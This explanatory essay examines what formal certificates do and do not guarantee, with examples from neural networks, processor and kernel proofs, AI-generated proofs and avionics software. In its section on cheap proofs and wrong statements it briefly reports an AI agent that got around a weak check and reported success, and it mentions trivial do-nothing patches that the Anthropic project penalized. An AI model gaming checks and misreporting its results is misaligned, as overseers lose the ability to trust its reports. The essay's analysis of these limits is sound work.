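# What formal certification can and cannot promise about the behavior of learned systems

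## What does a formal certificate state, and about what?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a precisely stated property. Engineers have applied it to processors, operating-system kernels and flight software, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, the learned systems behind most of today's artificial intelligence. This work produces a formal certificate, which is either a proof that the system has the property for every input in a given set or a statistical bound to the same effect with a stated probability of error.

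The usual alternative is testing, which means running the system on some inputs and looking at the results. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, showed how few of the possible inputs testing can cover. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications during its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones it would perform, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This is slightly too strong, because, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with only a few possible inputs can be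 tested on all of them, and a complete test is a proof, though few useful programs have so few inputs.

A proof avoids the 10,000 years of testing by examining how the mechanism works. Dijkstra argued that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's structure rather than treat it as a black box. Alan Turing had already done this in 1949 for a program that computes factorials. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts how Turing broke the program into single instructions, proved a small result about each, and combined the results into a proof that the program always stops and produces the factorial of its input.

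### The general form and its five parts

Most certificates fit one pattern:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D, \text{ the property } P(x, f(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

The system is $f$, viewed as a function that turns inputs into outputs. A single input is $x$, its output is $f(x)$, and $D$ is the set of inputs that the claim covers. $P$ is a true-or-false condition on an input and its output. For a program that never stops, such as an operating system, $x$ can be a whole sequence of inputs and $f(x)$ everything the program does in response.

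Albarghouthi gives a toy example. Let $f(x) = x + 1$, let $D$ be all numbers up to 0.1, and let $P$ require an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 produces 1.1, so the claim is false. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of successful cases can establish it.

The formula leaves out some things on which a certificate depends. Written out in full, a certificate has five parts. For a routine that sorts lists of numbers they are:

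1. The object proved about: a definition of the sorting function in a precise mathematical language.
2. The inputs covered: all finite lists of numbers, of any length.
3. The property: the output is in ascending order, and it is a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements with the same number of repeats.
4. The assumptions, which are everything the proof takes for granted: among others, that the compiler and the processor carry out the definition faithfully.
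5. The checker that accepts the proof: a program that goes through the argument step by step and rejects it if any step fails.

Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving such a routine correct, requires that for every list the result be sorted and be a rearrangement of the input. Both conditions are needed, because a function that always returned the empty list would meet the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would meet the second. Neither condition covers speed. In *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq*, Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) certified several versions of one sorting method, from an intuitive but very inefficient definition to a much more efficient one, and the slow version satisfies the property just as the fast one does.

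Rocq, one of the two systems they used, is a proof assistant, software in which people write proofs that a computer can check. A small kernel does the checking, and only the kernel has to be trusted. A bug in the software that helps find a proof does no harm as long as the kernel rejects bad proofs. Checking a proof is often far easier than finding one, and *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the same fact on a smaller scale. Take a program that determines whether the points of a network can be colored with two colors so that no link joins two points of the same color. If the answer is yes, the program also outputs a coloring. If the answer is no, it outputs a closed loop with an odd number of links, which can't be colored that way. Anyone can quickly check the coloring or the loop. The paper calls either one a "certificate", but it shows only that one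 output is correct for one input, whereas a certificate in the sense of the formula above covers every input in $D$ before the system has run on any of them.

The object in part 1 is always a model, however detailed. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what proofs about secure software deliver, illustrates this with the row-hammer attack, in which rapid access to some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbors. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. When a row-hammer attack succeeds, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the physical machine. Murray and van Oorschot sort assumptions by who has control over them. An operator can enforce some by configuring the system. Others concern what an attacker can do, and still others concern facts the system cannot enforce, such as whether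 hardware performs to its specification. On the view they report, a proof is useful because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions.

### Neural networks, and what "learned" means

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum $z$. The most common such function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ the table of weights and $b$ the list of constants, a ReLU layer computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$ and passes the results to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, but Albarghouthi's smallest example, $f(x) = \max(0, 2x + 1)$, has one weight and one constant,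 and turns 3 into 7 and −2 into 0.

An image classifier is a network that takes an image's pixels as input and outputs a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values between 0 and 1 and produces ten scores, one for each digit.

A training procedure sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs better fit a large set of examples. The system is called "learned" because its behavior comes from training data, and no one wrote a specification for it line by line.

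Anyone who has the network's weights has $f$ in full, as exactly as a programmer has the sorting routine. The difficulty is in specifying $P$. For ordinary software, the strongest thing to prove is functional correctness, which means that the program does exactly what its specification describes. Albarghouthi calls this unrealistic for learned tasks, because there is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why learning is used in the first place. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) raises the same problem for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Dijkstra's advice to give programs a structure that makes a proof manageable is also hard to follow, because ordinary training rewards a good fit to the examples, whatever the structure.

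### A certificate for an image classifier

Researchers therefore prove something narrower, most often that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Take one image $c$ of a handwritten 7. The object is the network with its trained weights. The inputs covered are all images in which every pixel differs from its counterpart in $c$ by at most 0.1, an infinite set if brightness can take any value. The property is that the network gives all of these images the same label as $c$. If that label is 7, the property amounts to nine inequalities, which state that 7 scores higher than each other digit on every covered image. One assumption is that the deployed program computes the same function as the mathematical network, even though computers round numbers. The checker is either the verification program itself, if its users trust it, or a smaller program that checks a proof the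 verification program produces.

This property requires only that the network give every nearby image the same label it gives $c$, whether or not that label is correct. If the network mistakes $c$ for a 1, the certificate can still be valid, and it then guarantees the same mistake for every nearby image.

The property is also local, meaning that it covers only inputs near one chosen input. A global property covers every input the system can receive, or at least every input of a kind that matters for the task. Albarghouthi gives the example of a robot controller that must not output "right" in any state with an obstacle on the robot's right. Local certificates do not combine into a global one. Certifying ten thousand images covers only the small regions around them, and the next photograph may lie outside all of those regions.

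We also cannot require local stability everywhere. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ten steps that each change pixels by at most 0.1 can turn any image into any other. A classifier whose label never changed within such a step would therefore give every image the same label. A useful classifier must change its label somewhere, and a person has to specify where it may.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

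A verifier is a program or procedure that tries to prove such claims. It is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property of the kind it handles. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound.

A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to certify a property that a network has. Consider a network with two identical ReLU units whose output is $\max(0,x) - \max(0,x) + 0.5$, where $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. The output is always 0.5, so it never drops below zero. But suppose a verifier tracks only the range of each unit. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the verifier bounds their difference between −1 and 1, and the output between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds are valid, but they include negative values, so the verifier cannot certify the property. A complete method would account for the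 fact that the two units are always equal, but it would usually need more computation.

A guarantee can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic guarantee means that $P$ holds for every $x$ in $D$. A probabilistic guarantee can allow a bounded failure rate as part of the certified property, and the certificate can also carry a risk of being wrong. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from $D$ and finds that $P$ holds for all of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent or higher, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The tester can therefore certify a failure rate below 0.1 percent, with a 5 percent risk that the sample was misleading. This result does not rule out any particular bad input, and it applies to real use only if real inputs arrive with the same frequencies as the sample. An attacker who searches for bad inputs breaks that assumption. Other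 statistical methods cover every input in a region and leave only the risk of a misleading sample.

### From specifications to goals

A specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. A requirement is what people want the system to do, and somebody has to write the specification from it. The distinction owes much to work by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson in the 1990s. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a requirement that only authorized people enter a building. A computer cannot sense authorization, so the specification is that the computer unlocks the door when a user enters a valid password. Meeting the specification meets the requirement only if authorized people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot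 remember them, the same program lets the wrong people in even though its proof still holds.

No proof about a program can show that its specification says what people meant. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". People can, however, compare different ways of stating the specification. The Princeton chapter gives two definitions of "sorted" and has students prove them equivalent, which raises confidence in both without proving that either is right. The worry is slight for sorting, because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. The gap is much larger between "the label survives a change of 0.1 per pixel" and "the network recognizes digits".

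Seshia and colleagues suggest writing a specification for the whole system and leaving the learned component without one, because it is hard to define a human in terms of pixels but easy to state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object. But proving that the car does so requires assuming a model of the traffic around it, and they concede that for rush hour in a city, it may be impossible even to list all the variables the model should contain.

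Goal-level assurance goes further: it is justified confidence that a system pursues the intended objective, including in situations nobody listed in advance. The object would be the whole AI system, acting over a long time. The inputs would have to include circumstances its developers never thought of, rather than just a neighborhood of one image. The property would be that the system pursues what its developers intended, and there is no agreed formula for that. The assumptions would have to describe how people and the rest of the world respond to what the system does. A checker could begin only once somebody had written all of this down. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a similar notion, the "perfection" of a piece of software, which means that it will never fail and that its requirements were judged to be the right ones. They doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability that software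 is perfect.

Existing certificates for neural networks mostly concern stability under small changes to an input. What separates them from an assurance that an AI system pursues its developers' intended goals, and can anyone close or bypass that gap?

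## What has been proved about processors, compilers and operating-system kernels, and has it held?

Engineers have been proving properties of commercial processors since the mid-1990s, and a research group finished a proof about an operating-system kernel in 2009. Enough time has passed to compare the proofs with what happened afterwards, and on the whole they have held. When these systems failed, the cause was usually a part that no proof covered, or a specification that was wrong or incomplete.

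### Processors

In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip used a lookup table for division, and five of the table's entries were missing. It computed 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. Nearly all other divisions were correct, so ordinary testing had little chance of exposing the fault. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, recalls that Intel's management wanted to prevent a repeat, and that in 1996 the company started proving properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit, the circuitry for numbers with fractional parts. Intel's rival AMD brought in specialists to produce a machine-checked proof of the division routine in its K5 processor, and later had arithmetic circuits in other chips proved correct.

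Arithmetic was a sensible place to start because division has an agreed definition but too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) is Intel's account of how far it had taken formal verification by the time of its Core i7 processor. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. Before a chip exists, engineers can test only a simulation of it, and the simulated Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished chip. All the simulation Intel's server farm did before manufacture was equivalent to a few minutes of running time on one real chip.

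The Core i7 project concerned the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions. These are the small steps into which the chip translates a program's instructions. Intel had mostly used proof to supplement testing on earlier chips, but this team made proof the main method. They kept simulation for early checks and a moderate amount of stress testing, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting scenario they can think of and try to trigger each one with random inputs.

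Their basic technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts zeros and ones on a circuit's input wires. A symbolic simulator puts variables there and computes a formula for every other wire. If the inputs of an AND gate are $a$ and $b$, its output is the formula "$a$ and $b$", and one run has covered all four combinations. For each microinstruction $op$, and each port $p$ through which it can enter the cluster, the team proved a statement of this form:

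$$D \wedge D_E \wedge D_I \;\Rightarrow\; wb(p) = spec(op, src(p))$$

The right-hand side means that the circuit writes back the result that the specification gives for the same source data. The left-hand side states the conditions. $D$ contains the basic ones, $D_E$ describes how the rest of the chip behaves toward the cluster, and $D_I$ describes the cluster's internal state.

The team could prove $D_I$ by finding an invariant, a condition that holds after start-up and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Their invariant had roughly 800 components. They could not prove the assumptions in $D_E$ from inside the cluster, so they turned them into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip. Many of the assumptions needed correcting.

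The work took about twenty person-years, with a team about as large as a testing team would have been. The proofs missed five bugs. Three reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any cluster of the design, and whole-chip testing caught the other two. Kaivola and colleagues traced two of the five to proofs that nobody had finished in time and the other three to incorrect specifications. In one of these three, the circuit and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and both lacked a change the designers had meant to make, so the two agreed and the proof succeeded. In another, the cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster exactly, but the protocol itself produced the wrong kind of error.

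This is Intel's own count, and it covers only bugs found before the chip was ready for production. But none of the five was a case where a finished proof against a correct specification turned out to be false. IBM also used formal verification, which Paruthi describes as growing from a specialized side activity into a core method for the POWER7 processor.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown. McLellan counts side-channel attacks like these as Intel's second great shock, after the division bug, and says the underlying weakness had been in plain view in modern processors for twenty years.

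The attacks exploit the way a fast processor guesses ahead. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading the item there. While the check is pending, the processor guesses that it will succeed and reads the item anyway. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, and its registers and memory hold exactly what they should. However, the discarded read may have fetched a secret byte from beyond the end of the list, and a second discarded read may have used that byte as part of an address. The data at that address is now in the cache, a small, fast memory that the processor does not restore. An attacker can work out the byte by timing a read from each candidate address, because the cached one is faster to read. Meltdown used the same cache trace to let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on chips where the permission check took effect too late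 to stop the discarded read.

A chip can do all this and still satisfy the equation that Intel proved for its microinstructions, since the equation relates values to values and has no term for time. Secrecy also needs a different kind of statement, one that compares two runs:

$$\text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ differ only in the secret, then } obs(x) = obs(x').$$

Here $obs$ is meant to cover everything an attacker can observe. If the people defining it include the outputs but don't think to include how long each step takes, a chip can leak information through timing even though its proof is correct.

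### A kernel and a compiler

An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a mistake in it can undermine everything that runs on top. The seL4 kernel is a small one, a microkernel, which leaves services such as device drivers to separate programs. The maintainers of seL4 describe a chain of proofs with four main levels, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

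1. Security properties. A program cannot change data without authorization (integrity), block another program's access to its resources (availability), or learn another program's information without permission (confidentiality).
2. The specification, which describes what the kernel does in response to every request, without the details of how. The maintainers proved that it enforces the security properties.
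3. The C code, which is what programmers wrote. The functional correctness proof ties it to the specification.
4. The binary, meaning the machine instructions that the processor executes. A further proof shows that they implement the C code as the previous proof understood it.

The links fit together because each one is a statement about sets of behaviors. If $B$ stands for everything a given level can do, then

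$$B(\text{binary}) \subseteq B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

Any property that holds for every behavior the specification allows must therefore hold for the binary. (Confidentiality compares pairs of runs, so proving it for the binary takes an extra argument.) Users don't need to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks its output. The proof also rules out many common programming errors. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists memory leaks, buffer overflows (in which a program writes past the end of a memory area) and several others. However, not every version of the kernel has every proof, and the security properties hold only if the people building a system on seL4 configure it correctly. If they give two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, the theorem does not guarantee isolation between them.

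The remaining doubt lies in the proofs' assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors are correct, as are about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its starting state. They also assume that the hardware works as modeled and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Some devices, such as disk controllers, can write to memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA), and the proofs assume that such devices are either absent or work correctly. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The maintainers acknowledge that this is untrue because the model omits timing, so the theorem does not rule out leaks like Spectre.

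The maintainers of seL4 report that in the more than fifteen years since the proof was completed in 2009, testing and use have turned up no functional correctness defects in the roughly 10,000 verified lines of code. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. Mature versions of seL4 without proofs, such as the multicore version, also had defects, though fewer than normal software.

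The people who built the kernel are also the ones reporting this record, and they count only departures from the specification. Any unhelpful behavior that the specification required would not be counted, so they also run tests to check that the interface does what its developers intended. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment either, because the unproved code includes much of the awkward work close to the hardware. Still, the same project produced the proved and unproved parts with similar care, and the defects turned up in the unproved parts.

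Outsiders have run a comparable test on CompCert, a compiler for the C language. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and CompCert comes with a proof that the instructions do what the source code specifies. Researchers at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith found errors in every compiler the team tried, including some in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. But it found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where it found bugs in all the other compilers. The seL4 maintainers quote the team as saying that, by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrongly translated code, after about six CPU-years of trying.

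### What proofs cost in 2026

For a long time, the main objection to formal verification was the labor it required. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI systems have since cut that labor drastically by writing proofs that a proof assistant then checks.

The largest project so far appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The project avoided the labor of writing specifications by taking over tests that already existed. Many libraries come with fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random bytes to the library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues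 explain how the project turned such a test into a theorem. It compiled the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with added instructions that make the program crash whenever it misuses memory. A tool then combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement to be proved, which runs roughly as follows:

$$\text{for every input under 64 MB and every response of the modeled system, the program ends normally.}$$

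Claude wrote the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the new version. Because the easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to make it do nothing, the project penalized patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and kept a log for auditing.

The work produced proofs for 239 test entry points and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that a typical program has about 18,000 machine instructions, which works out to some 33 lines of proof per instruction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash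 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The model covers only single-threaded programs whose code is all in one file. Most people run these libraries on other processors, x86 or ARM, and link them to a different, more complicated version of the standard C library. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete x86 program. The proof assumes one specific processor, and its theorem allows the program to crash during start-up.

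Other projects proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET mentions a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. They put the proof at over three million lines in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines, and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library.

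The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify it in 102 days, producing about 1.6 million lines of proof and finding 11 bugs. Their proof covers the boot code, the assembly code and DMA, all of which seL4's proof assumes work correctly. They also found a bug in the standard mathematical model of RISC-V they used.

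Their main theorem states, for example, that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of the listed errors. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to check that it does respond. They have not proved that it must respond. Nor have they proved that one program cannot obtain another's secrets, a property that seL4's proofs do address. Kaashoek and Zeldovich themselves designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and they gave the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper.

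### Cheap proofs and wrong statements

Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. They built a small library to show why. Its reading function should never return more data than remains in a stream, but it mistakenly checks each request against the stream's total length. If a program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain after the first request, but the function copies 40 again and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz harness reads only once before it closes the stream. A proof that the harness never crashes is therefore correct, but any program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

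They propose harnesses that cover every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges, because a proof must handle sequences of any length. Even a complete set of these proofs would not cover bugs that cause no crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs, such as a login routine accepting an expired password, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

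*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects reasons for caution about having AI write the specification as well. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database software Etcd coordinates its copies. It returned more or less the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, descriptions by leading models scored near 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real program.

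Another of their examples concerns a system that translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements. Researchers gave it a deliberately false step: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 45.) Its translation declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became a provable theorem.

Similar problems occur in working code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and proved, describes an encoder that was correct for only one of its parameter settings and a key-derivation routine that passed every proof obligation despite a transposition error. In one case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

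Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), however, found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in the Clever benchmark. But those problems are short, self-contained programming exercises that come with a description of what the code should do. Translating that description into formal language is much less work than working out what a large system is for, so I don't expect the figure to carry over to large systems.

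In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people supply the top-level contracts for a library and a fixed set of trusted facts, and an AI agent writes all the specifications in between. A mistake in an intermediate specification may make the proof fail, but it cannot make a false contract pass, as long as the agent doesn't change the contracts or the trusted facts. People then have to read only a small fraction of what the agent produces, but they do still have to read it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants everyone to name the property that was proved instead of speaking of "verified software". Keles argues that readers could rely on researchers' reputations and peer review to weed out trivial theorems when a proof took years, but can't now that proofs arrive millions of lines at a time.

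Wrong specifications caused three of the five bugs that Intel's verification missed on the Core i7, where people did all the work, so none of this is unique to AI.

### Why these objects suit proof

These results were possible because people designed processors, compilers and kernels to do a job that somebody had written down. Intel's team could start from two volumes describing the processor's instructions, and they spent the most effort on internal operations that lacked precise documentation. The zlib proof was based on a published standard.

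People also built these systems in parts, each with its own job. If one part can be in $m$ states and another in $n$, the pair can be in up to $m \times n$, and dozens of parts can have far too many combined states to check one by one. A proof can avoid the multiplication by showing that each part meets its specification as long as its neighbors meet theirs. Intel worked on whole clusters because these were the smallest units with clean, well-documented interfaces. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reasoned about one function, one processor core or one device at a time. A system need not be designed for proof. The xv6 kernel wasn't, but its programmers had reasons for believing that it worked, and a proof can make such reasons explicit. The invariants in the seL4 proof, for instance, record why it is safe to leave out certain checks.

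A trained neural network also has parts, its layers, but nobody specified what each layer must deliver to the next, and no designer had a reason for any particular weight. Anyone proving something about the network has to find the intermediate statements without such specifications or reasons to work from, or do without intermediate statements.

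## What does certification of flight software establish?

In aviation, "certified" normally means legally approved. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the manufacturer's evidence and decides that an aircraft meets the safety rules. It approves the software only as part of the aircraft. The approval does not require a mathematical proof, but a manufacturer may include proofs in its evidence, as Airbus has since about 2002.

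### From a hazard to a line of code

A jet's thrust reversers slow the aircraft after landing. If they opened in flight, everyone on board could die, so the designers write a system requirement that the reversers open only on the ground. Software enforces part of this requirement. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European authorities accept for airborne software, engineers first write high-level requirements. For example, the computer may open the reversers only if the wheels carry weight and are spinning, and the pilot has pulled the lever. The engineers then write low-level requirements, which describe single functions in enough detail to program from. Programmers turn these into source code and compile it.

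The standard demands evidence at every step. Each requirement must be traceable down to the code that implements it, and each piece of code must be traceable back up to a requirement. The amount of evidence depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Every condition within every decision |
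| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required |
| E | None | DO-178C sets no objectives |

The right-hand column concerns structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome of a decision by itself. The reverser decision has three conditions, which allow eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a different condition false. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so code that no test reaches may not serve any requirement. A forgotten requirement is harder to notice, because coverage can reach 100 percent even if the code for it was never written.

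*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) explains why the standard puts so much weight on the development process. Reviews and tests cannot prove the absence of errors, so confidence has to come from a disciplined process. The paper contrasts this with product-based assurance, in which engineers show that the finished program has the required properties.

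### Proof in place of tests

RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually called DO-333, sets out how proof can count toward approval. A proof doesn't run the program, so structural coverage doesn't apply to it. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four checks that replace it. Engineers must show that they have verified every requirement and justified every assumption. They must also show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, rule out unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, and look for code that matches no requirement. The supplement leaves this last check to review or other non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot, in general, find all missing requirements.

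Airbus had persuaded the authorities to accept proofs before the supplement existed. Its technique, unit proof, replaces tests of individual functions. An engineer writes a function's low-level requirements as a contract, which states what must be true before the function runs (the precondition) and afterwards (the postcondition). A tool called Caveat works backwards through the code. If the code sets $y = x + 1$ and the postcondition is $y \le 10$, the tool calculates that $x \le 9$ must hold beforehand, and a theorem prover checks that the precondition guarantees this. Airbus used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

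*Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reports that Airbus was replacing Caveat, by then obsolete, with a newer tool, Frama-C. Airbus was also introducing the CompCert compiler so that its proofs about source code would carry over to the machine instructions. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the first two years of the new process, which Airbus used on three new products. Developers had written 3,315 C functions, proved 98.5 percent of them against their contracts, and tested the rest. Only 75 functions needed a person to finish part of the proof by hand. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new in-house avionics.

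These are thousands of separate theorems, each about one function. When one function calls another, the caller's proof replaces the called function with a stand-in. Both functions' proofs can succeed even if the programmer who wrote the caller misunderstood what the called function does. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that industry had no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program meets its requirements. Airbus has continued to test how the parts work together, and the process that Brahmi and colleagues describe still includes integration testing.

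Airbus can use a tool called Astrée to prove a more limited property of whole programs, the absence of run-time errors such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or producing a number too large to store. For each point in the program, Astrée calculates a set that includes every value the variables could have there, and it raises an alarm if any value in the set would cause an error. Astrée is sound because the set leaves out no possible value, but it is incomplete because the set can include values that never occur, which makes some alarms false.

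In November 2003, the static analyzer Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. Airbus engineers then tried Astrée on a control program of about 200,000 lines. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) reports that the first run produced 467 alarms, which general tuning reduced to 327. Many of these came from one widely used function that divided by the difference between two neighboring entries in a table. Neighboring entries always differed, but Astrée did not track which entries the function was using, so it could not rule out a difference of zero. Setting Astrée to consider each table position separately reduced the alarms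 to 11, and the engineers eventually eliminated every false one. At least one alarm was genuine. It flagged a constant too large for its variable, though most compilers would have handled the constant as the programmer intended.

The result depended on fitting the tool to one family of programs, which repeat a fixed cycle of calculations at each tick of a clock. ANR's *INS*, a project description from France's research funding agency, reports that it took four years to get a version for programs with less regular timing to analyze 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, and that this version still raised many alarms.

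Souyris and Delmas write that freedom from run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". A program with no run-time errors, such as division by zero, can still give commands that crash the aircraft.

### One failure in a billion hours

European guidance, as the training company Sassofia (2024) restates it, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from an overall aim of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most a hundredth of that rate.

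Nobody can show by testing that a system meets this target. If a system fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $10^{-9}$, this chance has to be at most 5 percent at a rate of exactly $10^{-9}$. That requires

$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^{9} \text{ hours},$$

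or about 340,000 years without a single failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years, and the engineers could not change the software in that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined two ways around this. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of running the program.

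The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. The system then fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails with probability $p$ and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability about $3p^2$. When $p$ is one in a million, that is three in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even a test that found no shared failures would not show that the system meets the target. If shared failures occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not produce one, but the system would fail a hundred times as often as the target allows.

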